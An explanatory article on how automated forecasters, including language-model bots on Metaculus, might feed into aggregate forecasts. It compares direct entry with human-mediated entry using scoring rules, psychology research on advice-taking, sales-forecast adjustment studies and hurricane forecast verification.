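# Automated forecasters as direct contributors to aggregate forecasts

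## Two ways a program's forecast can reach an aggregate

An aggregate forecast is a single probability or probability distribution made by combining several forecasters' predictions. Public forecasting websites publish aggregates, and intelligence agencies have paid for research into them, because an aggregate tends to be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, one of the larger forecasting platforms, gives the usual explanation that an aggregate is less noisy and less biased than its typical contributor.

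Software now forecasts on the same questions as people. Between January and April 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots (automated forecasters with accounts on the platform) forecast on 297 questions, from Tesla's quarterly deliveries to a possible stock-market filing by OpenAI. Anyone who runs an aggregate has to decide what to do with such forecasts. In direct entry, the program's forecast goes into the combination as one more input. In human-mediated entry, people consider the program's forecast when making their own, and only the people's forecasts are combined.

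### Scoring a single forecast

In late 2024, Metaculus asked whether Nvidia would have the world's largest market capitalisation at the end of the year. Ten Pro forecasters, whom the platform selects for their record, gave a median probability of 72%. A bot called pgodzinai, built by the software engineer Phil Godzin, gave 3%. The question resolved No because Nvidia did not end the year as the largest company.

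Both numbers are probabilistic forecasts, which give the likelihood of an event rather than a yes or no. The Brier score measures the error of such a forecast as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The bot's score is 0.03² = 0.0009 and the Pros' is 0.72² = 0.5184. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

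Some studies add up the squared differences over all possible outcomes, so the Brier score runs from 0 to 2. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) uses this version, which gives a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question a score of 0.5. Comparing Brier scores across studies requires checking which version each one uses, because on yes-or-no questions this version gives scores twice as high as the other.

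The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Paying people in proportion to the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred is not proper. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that a meteorologist on that contract should announce 100% whenever she thinks rain is more likely than not. Metaculus bases its own scores on another proper rule, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Its head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between two forecasters' logarithms, and on the Nvidia question the bot beat the Pros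 by 124 points.

The bot outscored the Pros even though its published comments put Nvidia's market value at $1.2 trillion, when the real figure was about $3.6 trillion. Metaculus concluded that the Pros had plainly done the better analysis and lost anyway. Because this can happen on a single question, scores are only meaningful over many.

Forecasts on many questions can also show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gave 70% happen. Someone can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the question at hand, by reporting the long-run average every time. Skill also requires discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. In the 2024 tournament, the Pros and the top bot both looked well calibrated, but the Pros' average forecast was 44 percentage points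 higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with 26 points for the bot. Bots have come much closer to the Pros since then.

### Combining several forecasts

The simplest aggregate is the mean, which is 37.5% for the two Nvidia forecasts. A weighted mean counts some forecasters more heavily, usually those with better records or more recent forecasts. The median is the middle forecast, and a single outlier can hardly move it. Suppose three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. The median is 60% and the mean is 53%. If the lowest forecast drops to 1%, the mean falls to 47% but the median stays at 60%. Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts for its Community Prediction, the aggregate it displays on each question.

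A third method averages log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The bot's 3% becomes −3.48 and the Pros' 72% becomes +0.94. Their average is −1.27, which converts back to 22%. This is well below the mean of 37.5% because log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, which gives a forecast close to certainty more influence on the result. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* defends this method with an example in which a monster is under one of three beds. One expert has checked the first bed, another has checked the second, and each splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two beds. Averaging their probabilities gives the third bed about 50%. Averaging log-odds gives it about 95%, which is what someone who had talked to both experts would conclude.

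The same stretching makes the method sensitive to overconfidence. If the bot had forecast 0.1%, the lowest figure Metaculus accepts, the mean would have fallen from 37.5% to 36%, and the log-odds average from 22% to 5%.

The next step is often extremizing, which pushes the combined forecast away from the starting point, typically 50%, by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above 1. Whether that is wise depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. The thesis gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each correctly reports a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip. The right aggregate is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips, but a plain average of their forecasts is 2/3 either way. The right multiplier is 1 in the first case and about 1.6 in the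 second. According to the thesis, Satopää and colleagues (2014) got good results on real forecasting data by doubling the average log-odds (a total weight of 2).

The plain mean is still useful. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), which works out when to extremize and when to do the reverse, quotes an older finding by Winkler and Poses that simple averages do about as well as more complex methods or better. Complex methods have more settings to tune, and with few resolved questions it is easy to tune them to noise.

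For a quantity such as a price or a vaccination count, each forecaster supplies a probability distribution. The usual aggregate is a mixture, which averages the probabilities that the forecasters give to each value. Suppose a person expects a price of about 100 and a program expects about 140, both with a standard deviation of 10. An equally weighted mixture has two peaks, a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of about 22, so the disagreement adds uncertainty. Averaging the quantiles instead (the two medians, the two 90th percentiles and so on) gives a single peak at 120 with a standard deviation of 10, even though neither forecaster thought 120 likely. Metaculus uses the mixture when it pools teams of forecasters on numeric questions. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the median probability for each option and rescales the results to sum to 100%.

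### Kinds of program

An automated forecaster is any software that produces a forecast without a person deciding the number. People still write the code, pick the data and word the prompts. Four kinds matter here, and they differ in what they can forecast.

Time-series models extrapolate from a series of past numbers. Exponential smoothing predicts from an average of past values that gives older values less weight, while ARIMA models predict from recent values, changes and errors. To answer a question such as whether petrol in Nairobi will cost more than a given threshold in November, the software forecasts a distribution for the price and calculates the share above the threshold. The method takes little computation and is consistent. It can't be used where no series exists, and Benjamin and colleagues could match a series to only about 45% of the 398 geopolitical questions in their study.

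Some of the remaining questions suit a task-specific statistical model, which an analyst builds for one type of event using whatever data help predict it. The same team had models for election results and for the departure of national leaders. Most of its models covered very few questions or were not very accurate.

The bots on forecasting platforms are mostly language-model agents. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) defines a forecasting agent as any system in which a language model contributes to a scored prediction of something not yet observed. In the simplest agents, the model receives a question and returns a probability. Metaculus's own bots are slightly more complex. They give the model a summary of recent news and ask it to set out the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer before it states a probability.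 More elaborate agents search the web, call other tools and revise as they go. The winner of the 2026 tournament ran several research processes in parallel and combined repeated runs.

Many of these bots are therefore small aggregates themselves. Godzin's 2024 bot queried one language model three times and another five times, threw out the two most extreme answers and averaged the remaining six. The platform receives such a bot's output as one forecaster's prediction, though it combines several model runs that share prompts and news sources.

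Trading programs buy and sell contracts on a prediction market instead of submitting probabilities. A contract might pay $1 if the event happens, and a program whose estimate is 60% profits on average by buying below 60 cents if that estimate is accurate. The market price serves as the aggregate, so trades enter it directly, with weight that depends on the money behind them. In a market scoring rule, introduced by economist Robin Hanson, each trader moves the current probability and receives the score of the new figure minus the score of the old one. A program that moved the Nvidia probability from 72% to 3% would have gained 0.5175 Brier points on the actual outcome, and would have lost 0.8625 had Nvidia finished first.

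### Arrangements and effective weight

An aggregator can also combine the two basic arrangements by showing people the program's forecast and giving it a weight of its own, as Benjamin and colleagues did in their trial of a system called SAGE. Or it can publish the program's forecast beside a human aggregate that leaves it out; Metaculus excludes bots from its aggregates by default.

The weight in the aggregation formula is a poor guide to how much influence a program has under any of these. Suppose people would have averaged h on their own, and the program says r. On seeing r, people move a share a of the way towards it, so their new average is (1 − a)h + ar. The aggregator then gives the program a direct weight w and the people 1 − w. Collecting the terms in r gives the program's effective weight:

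w + (1 − w)a

With w = 0.2 and a = 0.4, the program's total weight is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, although it appears to be only 0.2. These are the results of applying the arrangements to the Nvidia forecasts, treating the 72% as if it had been people's average before they saw the bot's 3%.

| Arrangement | Direct weight (w) | Movement by people (a) | Effective weight | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
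| Separate publication, unread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72% |
| Direct entry | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 58% |
| Human-mediated entry | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 44% |
| Both together | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 36% |

On these numbers, the program has twice as much influence when its forecast reaches the aggregate through people as when it gets a fifth of the vote directly. Separate publication avoids this only until forecasters start looking at the program's page before entering their own numbers, at which point it becomes human-mediated entry, even though nobody chose that.

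A value of 0.4 for a is within the range of averages found in psychology experiments. Psychologists call this quantity the weight of advice, and measure it by recording a person's estimate before and after they see a recommendation. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advice whose description suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high quality. With w still at 0.2, that range gives effective weights from 0.46 to 0.58. Experienced forecasters working on questions they chose themselves may well move less, and anyone who never opens the program's forecast has an a of zero, which lowers the average. If only half of the people look, and they move 40% of the way, the effective weight falls to 0.36.

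*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* puts the typical mean in such studies at 0.3 and relays a warning from Soll and Larrick that such a mean can come from a mixture of strategies, even if no one splits the difference. The distinction matters a lot for a median forecast but not for a mean. If everyone moves 40% of the way towards the program, the forecasts keep their order and the median also moves 40% of the way, so it loses its usual protection against a single odd input. If instead four people in ten copy the program and six ignore it, the median stays within the range of the six's own forecasts.

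Extremizing can count the same evidence twice when a program's forecast reaches the aggregate by both routes. In the coin example, if only the program sees a flip, it reports 2/3, and a person with no evidence of her own may copy it. The aggregator then has two forecasts of 2/3, and a formula tuned for separate evidence will combine them into 3/4, even though both rest on the same flip.

The choice between the arrangements depends on accuracy, auditability and resistance to gaming. Accuracy is the aggregate's score over many resolved questions. Auditability is how well an outsider can later establish what the program forecast, what information it used, and how far it moved the aggregate. The code contains w, but a goes unrecorded unless people log their own forecasts before seeing the program's. Resistance to gaming is how hard it is to shift the aggregate by means other than forecasting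 well, such as opening extra accounts or planting text where a bot will find it.

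## The case for entering programs' forecasts directly

The argument for direct entry grew out of long-running psychology research comparing human judgment with simple formulas. Supporters think people are good at finding information but poor at weighing it, so they argue that an aggregator should fix a program's weight in advance instead of letting each forecaster decide how much to trust it.

### Clinical and mechanical prediction

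In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a prediction, such as whether a patient will relapse. In the clinical method, a person might read the file, discuss the case with colleagues and form an impression. In the mechanical method, the person puts the facts into an equation or a table and accepts the result. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated the case for the mechanical method in *Science* in 1989. Part of their argument was that an equation always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a clinician may not.

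Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies comparing the two methods and described the mechanical method as "almost invariably equal to or superior" in accuracy. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, then ran a meta-analysis of predictions about human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Most of the rest were close to ties. For an advocate of mechanical prediction, a tie is good enough because an equation costs almost nothing to run once built.

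Part of the case for entering programs' forecasts directly is that a model can predict better than experienced people. Suppose products sell 100 units a month on average, and one product sells 150. Some of the excess is probably luck, so the best forecast for next month is lower than 150. If sales in successive months have a correlation of 0.6 and vary equally, it is 130. Cox and Summers, in *Heuristics and Biases in the Intuitive Projection of Retail Sales*, found that experienced shop buyers corrected too little for this effect. A model that applied the correction predicted sales better than they did.

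It is less clear how much of this applies to forecasting platforms. Relapses and monthly sales have many similar past cases to which an equation can be fitted, while a question about whether a particular company will go public has far fewer. A language-model agent is also a poor example of a mechanical method, because it can give different probabilities when run twice on the same question. (Godzin's bot pooled several runs.) The literature supports using a fixed rule to combine forecasts more strongly than it supports any particular program, and direct entry provides such a rule even if the program is erratic.

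### Half model, half manager

The best-known test of such a rule is Blattberg and Hoch's *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), which compared simple statistical models with managers' forecasts in five business situations. In all five, a combination of model and manager had a higher R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, than either alone. On average the combination raised R² by 0.09 over the better single input, a gain of 16%, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. Blattberg and Hoch cross-validated these figures by fitting the models on some of the data and testing them on the rest. They also assessed the simplest weighting, the equal split in the paper's subtitle, "50% Model + 50% Manager".

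Averaging works because errors partly cancel. If the model forecasts sales of 100, the manager forecasts 140 and actual sales are 110, their errors are 10 and 30, an average of 20. The average forecast, 120, misses by only 10. Errors cancel in this way when the two forecasts bracket the outcome, meaning that one is too high and the other too low. If actual sales are 150, both forecasts are too low, with errors of 50 and 10, and the average forecast misses by 30, the same as their average error. An equal average can therefore do worse than the better forecaster, but its absolute error is never larger than the average of the two forecasters' absolute errors.

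The same point in terms of squared error shows how good the weaker forecaster has to be. Suppose neither is biased, the better one's typical error is 1, the other's is k, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The average then has an expected squared error of

(1 + k² + 2ρk) / 4

With k = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the average's mean squared error is 0.75, a quarter less than either forecaster's alone. At this correlation, giving the weaker forecaster half the weight is better than giving it none until its errors are about 30% larger than the better forecaster's (k ≈ 1.3). If the errors are uncorrelated, the limit is about k = 1.7.

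Equal weights also held up on average in a much larger dataset, from a pharmaceutical firm based in the Netherlands. Its headquarters produced automatic sales forecasts from past sales alone and sent them to about fifty experts in 37 countries, who then made their own. Franses and Legerstee's *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009) looked for the mix of the two that would have been most accurate. It tested 21 weights, from all expert to all model in steps of 5%, for each country and each of twelve forecasting horizons, or 444 cases in total. A mixture was most accurate in 89% of cases, the expert alone in about 5% and the model alone in about 6%. The best weights averaged close to 50%.

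The 89% is somewhat inflated, because Franses and Legerstee chose each weight using the same outcomes on which they scored it. Some mixture will nearly always win under those conditions, if only by a little. But the experts had already seen the model's forecasts, and if they had used them well, adding the model again would have helped little. In the effective-weight formula, a direct weight of 0.5 on top of any movement by the experts toward the model means that the model's best total weight was above one half.

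A related paper, *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010), suggests why the experts fell short. It found that the experts' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse, and traced this to experts putting too much weight on their own contribution. The gains from mixing show that the experts' knowledge was still useful, but they adjusted too much in response to it. A fixed 50/50 average halves the adjustment, so if an expert's forecast is 40 units above the model's, the average is only 20 above. It also halves any habitual bias in the adjustments.

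Laboratory evidence also supports combining forecasts. In *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts*, two groups of people forecast 68 monthly time series by two different methods. Combining their forecasts with each other or with those from exponential smoothing improved accuracy.

### What a human relay can lose

The share a by which people move towards a program's forecast differs between people and between questions. Suppose a* is the share that would give the lowest expected squared error. If people move by ā on average, and their shares vary around ā with variance v for reasons unrelated to who is right, the expected squared error of one person's forecast exceeds the minimum by

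D² × [(ā − a*)² + v]

where D² is the average squared gap between the person's original forecast and the program's. The first term in the brackets is the cost of discounting the program, and v is the cost of inconsistency.

For illustration, let a* be 0.5, as the half-and-half rule implies, and let ā be 0.37, the average that Bailey and colleagues found for advice with a neutral description. If the gap is typically 30 percentage points, discounting adds about 0.0015 to the Brier score. If the shares have a standard deviation of 0.3, inconsistency adds 0.0081, more than five times as much. Averaging over 20 people whose shares vary independently reduces the error from inconsistency to about 0.0004 but leaves the error from discounting unchanged. The aggregator can then offset the discounting by giving the program a direct weight of about 0.2, which raises its effective weight to one half.

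Several things distort the weight people give a program's forecast. *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter on forecasting in organisations, notes that people find statistical models hard to understand and tend to discount a forecast more when it comes from a model than from a person. It also describes laboratory experiments by Lawrence and colleagues (2002) in which people accepted software's forecast more readily if they could choose among several models, though having a choice is a poor reason to trust the model chosen.

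People also judge forecasts by whether they look plausible. *Integration of Discrepant Sales Forecasts*, by Roggeveen and Johar, reports five experiments on how managers combine two sales projections. The managers thought of a range of plausible sales and gave less weight to a projection that fitted it badly, which biased their estimates. A program's forecast is most valuable when the program has picked up something people have missed, but it will also look least plausible to them then.

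Franses and Legerstee, in *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, describe two types of expert in the recent literature: those who start from the model's forecast and those who ignore it. An aggregator who sees only the final forecasts can't easily tell which type of expert made them.

People can also lose trust in a program after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. They found that people who had seen a program err became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Any program that gives honest probabilities will eventually provoke this reaction. If a perfectly calibrated program gives 80% to five unrelated events, there is a 67% chance that at least one won't happen. A formula that updates the program's weight from its scores would hardly react to one such miss.

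Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), however, found that people often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. This is compatible with the earlier finding if people trust programs at first and lose that trust when they see them fail. It weakens the claim that people will always underuse a program, but it doesn't make the relay more predictable. The same program could have too little influence one month and too much the next, depending on what people had recently seen it do.

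People can also make good use of a model when they have the right support. *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems* reports that people tended to forecast by recalling a similar past case and adjusting it slightly, which worked poorly when outcomes were hard to predict. Giving them a simple linear model and a database of past cases improved their forecasts significantly. This supports showing people a program's output, but it compares people who had the tools with people who did not. The case for direct entry depends on whether people with a model do better than a fixed average.

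### Too many forecasts to check

Even a perfect judge of advice has limited time. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected about 66,000 forecasts for 1,536 products at four companies, where software made an initial forecast and staff could change it. They note that planners generally cannot give every product individual attention. The three manufacturers, which forecast monthly, adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer, which made far more forecasts and made them weekly, adjusted 14% in one product group and 8% in the other.

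More attention would not necessarily have helped. The adjusted forecasts were biased and did not make the best use of the available information, and planners handled good news about demand much worse than bad news. Fildes and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which people kept making needless adjustments even while a display showed them that these were reducing their accuracy and costing them money. Adjustments did tend to help in experiments where people had reliable information about an event the model left out, such as a sales promotion. An advocate of direct entry can accept this and still object to letting people adjust every forecast.

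At the retailer, a forecast that nobody adjusted still went into the company's plans. On a platform that counts only human forecasts, a question that nobody answers gets no aggregate, and one that three people answered in March may still have the same aggregate in June. SAGE used machine forecasts on questions with few human ones. Programs can also update forecasts more often. Spending five minutes on each of the 297 questions in the 2026 Metaculus tournament would take one person about 25 hours, so volunteers won't update them all every hour, but a program can if someone pays for the computation.

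### Scorable functions

In 2024, Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) proposed taking direct entry further by having forecasters submit scorable functions, his term for code that produces forecasts. A scorable function takes a description of what someone wants to know, such as a country and a year, and returns a probability or a probability distribution. The code can contain anything from one line of arithmetic to a neural network, and it can express a person's judgment as well as patterns in data.

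Gooen considers a question such as whether some event will happen in 2024. A forecaster who gives it 90% in January might plan to lower that gradually to 10% by December if nothing happens. A bot can submit the new number each day, but then the platform stores hundreds of separate forecasts that all follow from one simple formula, and nobody else can see the plan behind them. If the forecaster instead submits the formula as a scorable function, the platform can calculate the forecast for any date. The function can also take other inputs, such as the current probability of a related event, so that the forecast changes when they do.

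One of QURI's examples asks for the life expectancy that the website Our World in Data will report for any country in any year from 2025 to 2100. A simple function could extend the recent trend and become less certain with distance. Suppose a country's life expectancy was 80 years in 2024 and has been rising by 0.15 years annually. For a future year T, the function might return a normal distribution with

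mean = 80 + 0.15 × (T − 2024)

standard deviation = 0.4 × √(T − 2024)

For this country in 2028, it returns a mean of 80.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. For 2060, it returns 85.4 and 2.4. Given a starting value and a trend for each of about 200 countries, the same few lines of code produce about 15,000 distributions, far more than anyone would enter by hand.

Scoring works as it does for ordinary forecasts. When the 2028 figure comes out, the platform calls the function with that country and year and applies a rule announced in advance, for example the natural logarithm of the probability density that the function gave to the actual figure. Suppose a rival function returned a mean of 81 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If life expectancy turns out to be 81.4, the original function scores −1.20 and the rival −0.55, so the rival wins. If it turns out to be 79.8, the original again scores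 −1.20 but the rival drops to −3.11, because its mean was too high and its standard deviation was small. The platform repeats this for every country and year with a published figure and averages the results. Forecasters may replace their functions, and under QURI's plan the platform scores every version.

The platform combines functions by calling them all with the same inputs and pooling their outputs. An equal mixture of these two functions for 2028 has a mean of 80.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. The platform could also vary the weights by input, giving one function more influence for rich countries and another more for distant years. Nobody has to look at any of the 15,000 combinations before they enter the aggregate.

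A good score on so many forecasts can be weaker evidence of skill than it seems. A pandemic would lower life expectancy in most countries at once, so 200 national results from one year amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests. Forecasts for near years also resolve long before those for distant years, and a function that is accurate for 2028 may be very inaccurate for 2080.

Parts of the idea already exist in specialised settings. QURI points to Kaggle, where contestants submit models that run against hidden test data, and to Numerai, a hedge fund that gathers prediction models through weekly tournaments and scores them on live data. Neither platform accepts functions for arbitrary questions about the future. A platform that did would have to solve engineering problems such as running other people's code cheaply and letting functions call one another.

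Readers of the proposal raised the more basic difficulty that most forecasters don't think in functions. On the life-expectancy question, one commenter predicted that life expectancy would follow its trend until a cure for cancer arrived around 2030, then jump by three years in rich countries and, two years later, by a year and a half in poor ones. He thought a sentence described this view better than any code would, and that even skilled programmers would find most of their forecasts hard to write as functions.

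Gooen replied that the sentence was too imprecise to score because it expressed no uncertainty about the cure or the size of the jumps. If the forecaster gives the cure a 10% chance of having raised life expectancy by 2032, the example country's mean for that year rises from 81.2 to 81.5, and values around 84 become more likely. If he is certain of the cure, the mean is 84.2. The sentence is compatible with both forecasts, whereas code would have to specify the probability. Gooen also argued that a linear or exponential trend with suitable uncertainty would capture about 90% of the benefit, and he had a language model turn a version of the commenter's view into working code. Using a language model makes the programming easier, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

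He later became much less enthusiastic about the idea because of language models. He came to expect that people would ask a model for a forecast when they needed one, and that the model would do most of the work then. He thought rating the model as a whole would matter more than rating any function it wrote, though he still saw some use for functions as one kind of output from such models. The case for direct entry still holds, but a language model is a less well-defined thing to enter than a stored function. A stored function gives the same forecast when someone reruns it years later with the same inputs, but a language model on a company's servers may not.

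## The case for keeping human judges in between

Supporters of human-mediated entry can accept that people often weigh evidence badly. They argue that people sometimes know something decisive that a program doesn't, and should be able to act on it before the program's forecast enters the aggregate. The standard example comes from Meehl, even though he thought mechanical prediction was usually more accurate.

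### The broken leg

In Meehl's example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. A sensible person who learns that he has just broken his leg would lower the forecast to nearly zero. The equation has no variable for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data used to build it. Adding one would not fix the problem, since the professor might instead have food poisoning or a flight to catch. People can allow for any of these without having seen a similar case, because they understand what going to the cinema involves.

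A time-series model of petrol prices in Nairobi has the same weakness. If the government announced a subsidy yesterday, the model will keep extrapolating from the old prices, but anyone who read the announcement can correct its forecast.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied in 1989 that clinicians who can overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so their mistaken changes outnumber their correct ones. A persuasive story about why a case is different can feel just like a genuine exception.

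How often a person must be right to improve on an equation's forecast depends on how far she moves it. Suppose the equation gives 90%, but she sees an exception and thinks the chance is 2%. Her 2% is correct in a share g of these cases, and the equation's 90% is correct in the rest. The forecast with the lowest expected Brier score is a share g of the way from 90% to 2%. Moving all the way to 2% beats staying at 90% only if g is above one half, but moving a share s of the way helps whenever s is less than 2g. If she is right a quarter of the time, moving all the way adds about 0.39 to the expected Brier score, while moving a quarter of the way lowers it by about 0.05.

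Language-model agents also weaken the argument for human judges, because they can read about the broken leg. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that revises a statistical forecast using outside information, as companies' demand planners do now. The agent can make only certain kinds of revision and has to support them with evidence. People still have the advantage when they know facts an agent can't find, such as what a customer told a sales manager on the phone this morning. Someone forecasting a company's stock-market filing from news reports rarely has a fact like that, so the argument is stronger inside firms than on public platforms.

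### Adjustments to sales forecasts

Companies that forecast demand come close to testing the broken-leg argument every month, because sales soon show whether planners were right to change the software's forecasts.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the best-known study, covers more than 60,000 forecasts from the three manufacturers and one retailer in their earlier working paper. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

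The working paper by Fildes and colleagues breaks down the roughly 13,000 forecasts that planners adjusted. Errors are percentages of actual sales, and the means leave out extreme values.

| Adjustment | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |
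| Retailer, upward | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20.5% |

At the manufacturers, upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the mean error, so a minority of the adjustments must have gone badly wrong. Percentage error somewhat exaggerates the damage because it penalizes forecasts that are too high more heavily than those that are too low. Forecasting 300 units when sales are 100 counts as a 200% error, while forecasting 100 when sales are 300 counts as only 67%.

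Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame the upward errors on optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They think large adjustments do better because senior managers will notice if one fails, so a planner who makes one is likely to have a good reason. They suspect that planners made many of the small adjustments to show that they were still doing their job. This account fits the manufacturers' upward adjustments, which went in the right direction 55% of the time in the smaller half and 74% in the larger half.

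Fildes and Goodwin reported an average gain of 3.6 percentage points from adjustments at the manufacturers, and wrote that banning upward adjustments would have raised it to over 20. The higher figure appears to be an average over downward adjustments alone. Across all the adjusted forecasts included in the 3.6-point average, the table implies that such a ban would have produced a gain of about 9 points.

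Planners were better at finding weak forecasts than at correcting them. At the manufacturers, the software's median error was 13.6% on forecasts that planners left alone and over 20% on those they changed. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes similar results from studies by Mathews and Diamantopoulos at a British healthcare company. Managers picked out inaccurate forecasts well and improved accuracy overall, but introduced an optimistic bias. The same review cites Sanders and Ritzman (1992), who found that experienced warehouse planners outperformed statistical forecasts when demand was highly variable, but not when it was steady.

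The largest follow-up, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and is less favourable to the planners. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, particularly when they were large. The study found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they seemed to react instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. This is a serious problem for the broken-leg argument, which depends on people having extra knowledge and using it well. Using a formula to correct the adjusted forecasts for bias made them more accurate.

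People adjusted forecasts better when they had a specific event to account for and a procedure for estimating its effect. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) describes two case studies by Marmier and Cheikhrouhou (2010) in which planners used such a procedure. Their forecasts were more accurate than both unaided adjustments and the statistical forecasts alone. On this evidence, people should change a program's forecast only when they can name a fact it leaves out and estimate that fact's effect.

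### Revisions to hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center allows a closer comparison of the two ways of using programs. Every six hours, its forecasters study the output of several models and issue an official forecast of a storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. This is human-mediated entry, because the models affect the official forecast only through people. The center also scores consensus forecasts, which are a form of direct entry because they combine models by formula. One of these, HCCA, combines the models based on their past performance and is designed to correct their biases.

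The center measures skill as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline, which uses the storm's recent motion and the behavior of past storms but no data on the current atmosphere. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that official forecasts of storm tracks had about the same skill as the best consensus forecasts over 2023–25, and that the best individual model was about 5% behind both. Putting people between the models and the final track forecast was therefore about as accurate as combining the models with a good formula.

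In 2025, the official track forecasts beat the consensus forecasts in the Atlantic, but the average of a set of forecasts from Google DeepMind's machine-learning model was slightly more accurate than the official ones from 12 to 72 hours ahead, even though the center's forecasters had the model's output to help them. The DeepMind average also excelled in the eastern Pacific from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The forecasters were using AI models in live operations for the first time, and output from some of these models did not always arrive in time. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that DeepMind's output gave them the confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts for Hurricane Melissa.

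Forecasts of storm intensity show a similar change. DeepMind beat the official forecast over most periods in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) shows DeepMind level with the official forecast up to 6 September 2026, and HCCA ahead of both. These 2026 results cover only part of the season, so the ranking may change.

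People still did better in some important cases. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts in 2025 predicted rapid intensification, a sharp strengthening of a storm in a short time, better than the models did. Over 2023–25, the official track forecasts four and five days ahead also changed less from one update to the next, which helps anyone planning an evacuation. The National Weather Service tells the public that its official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any individual model over many storms. This fairly describes the three-year record, but not short-range Atlantic track forecasts in 2025.

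Results for everyday weather suggest that how much people improve a forecast depends on the model they start from. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, found that forecasters had improved on raw models of heavy rainfall by 20% to 40% over two decades. By 2018, the weather service also had an automated blend of models with statistical corrections. The meteorologist Cliff Mass (2018) showed that this blend matched or beat human forecasters on temperature up to a week ahead and beat them on rainfall over 12-hour periods. A formula could therefore make much of the correction that people had been adding to raw models.

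### Answering for a forecast

Besides accuracy, accountability is a reason to keep a person involved. Someone who acts on a forecast may want to ask why the number is so high, what would change it, and who is responsible if it was careless. A judge who expects these questions may also take more care. The chapter *Judgmental adjustments* in OTexts' online forecasting textbook recommends making people document and justify their changes to a forecast, because this discourages unnecessary ones.

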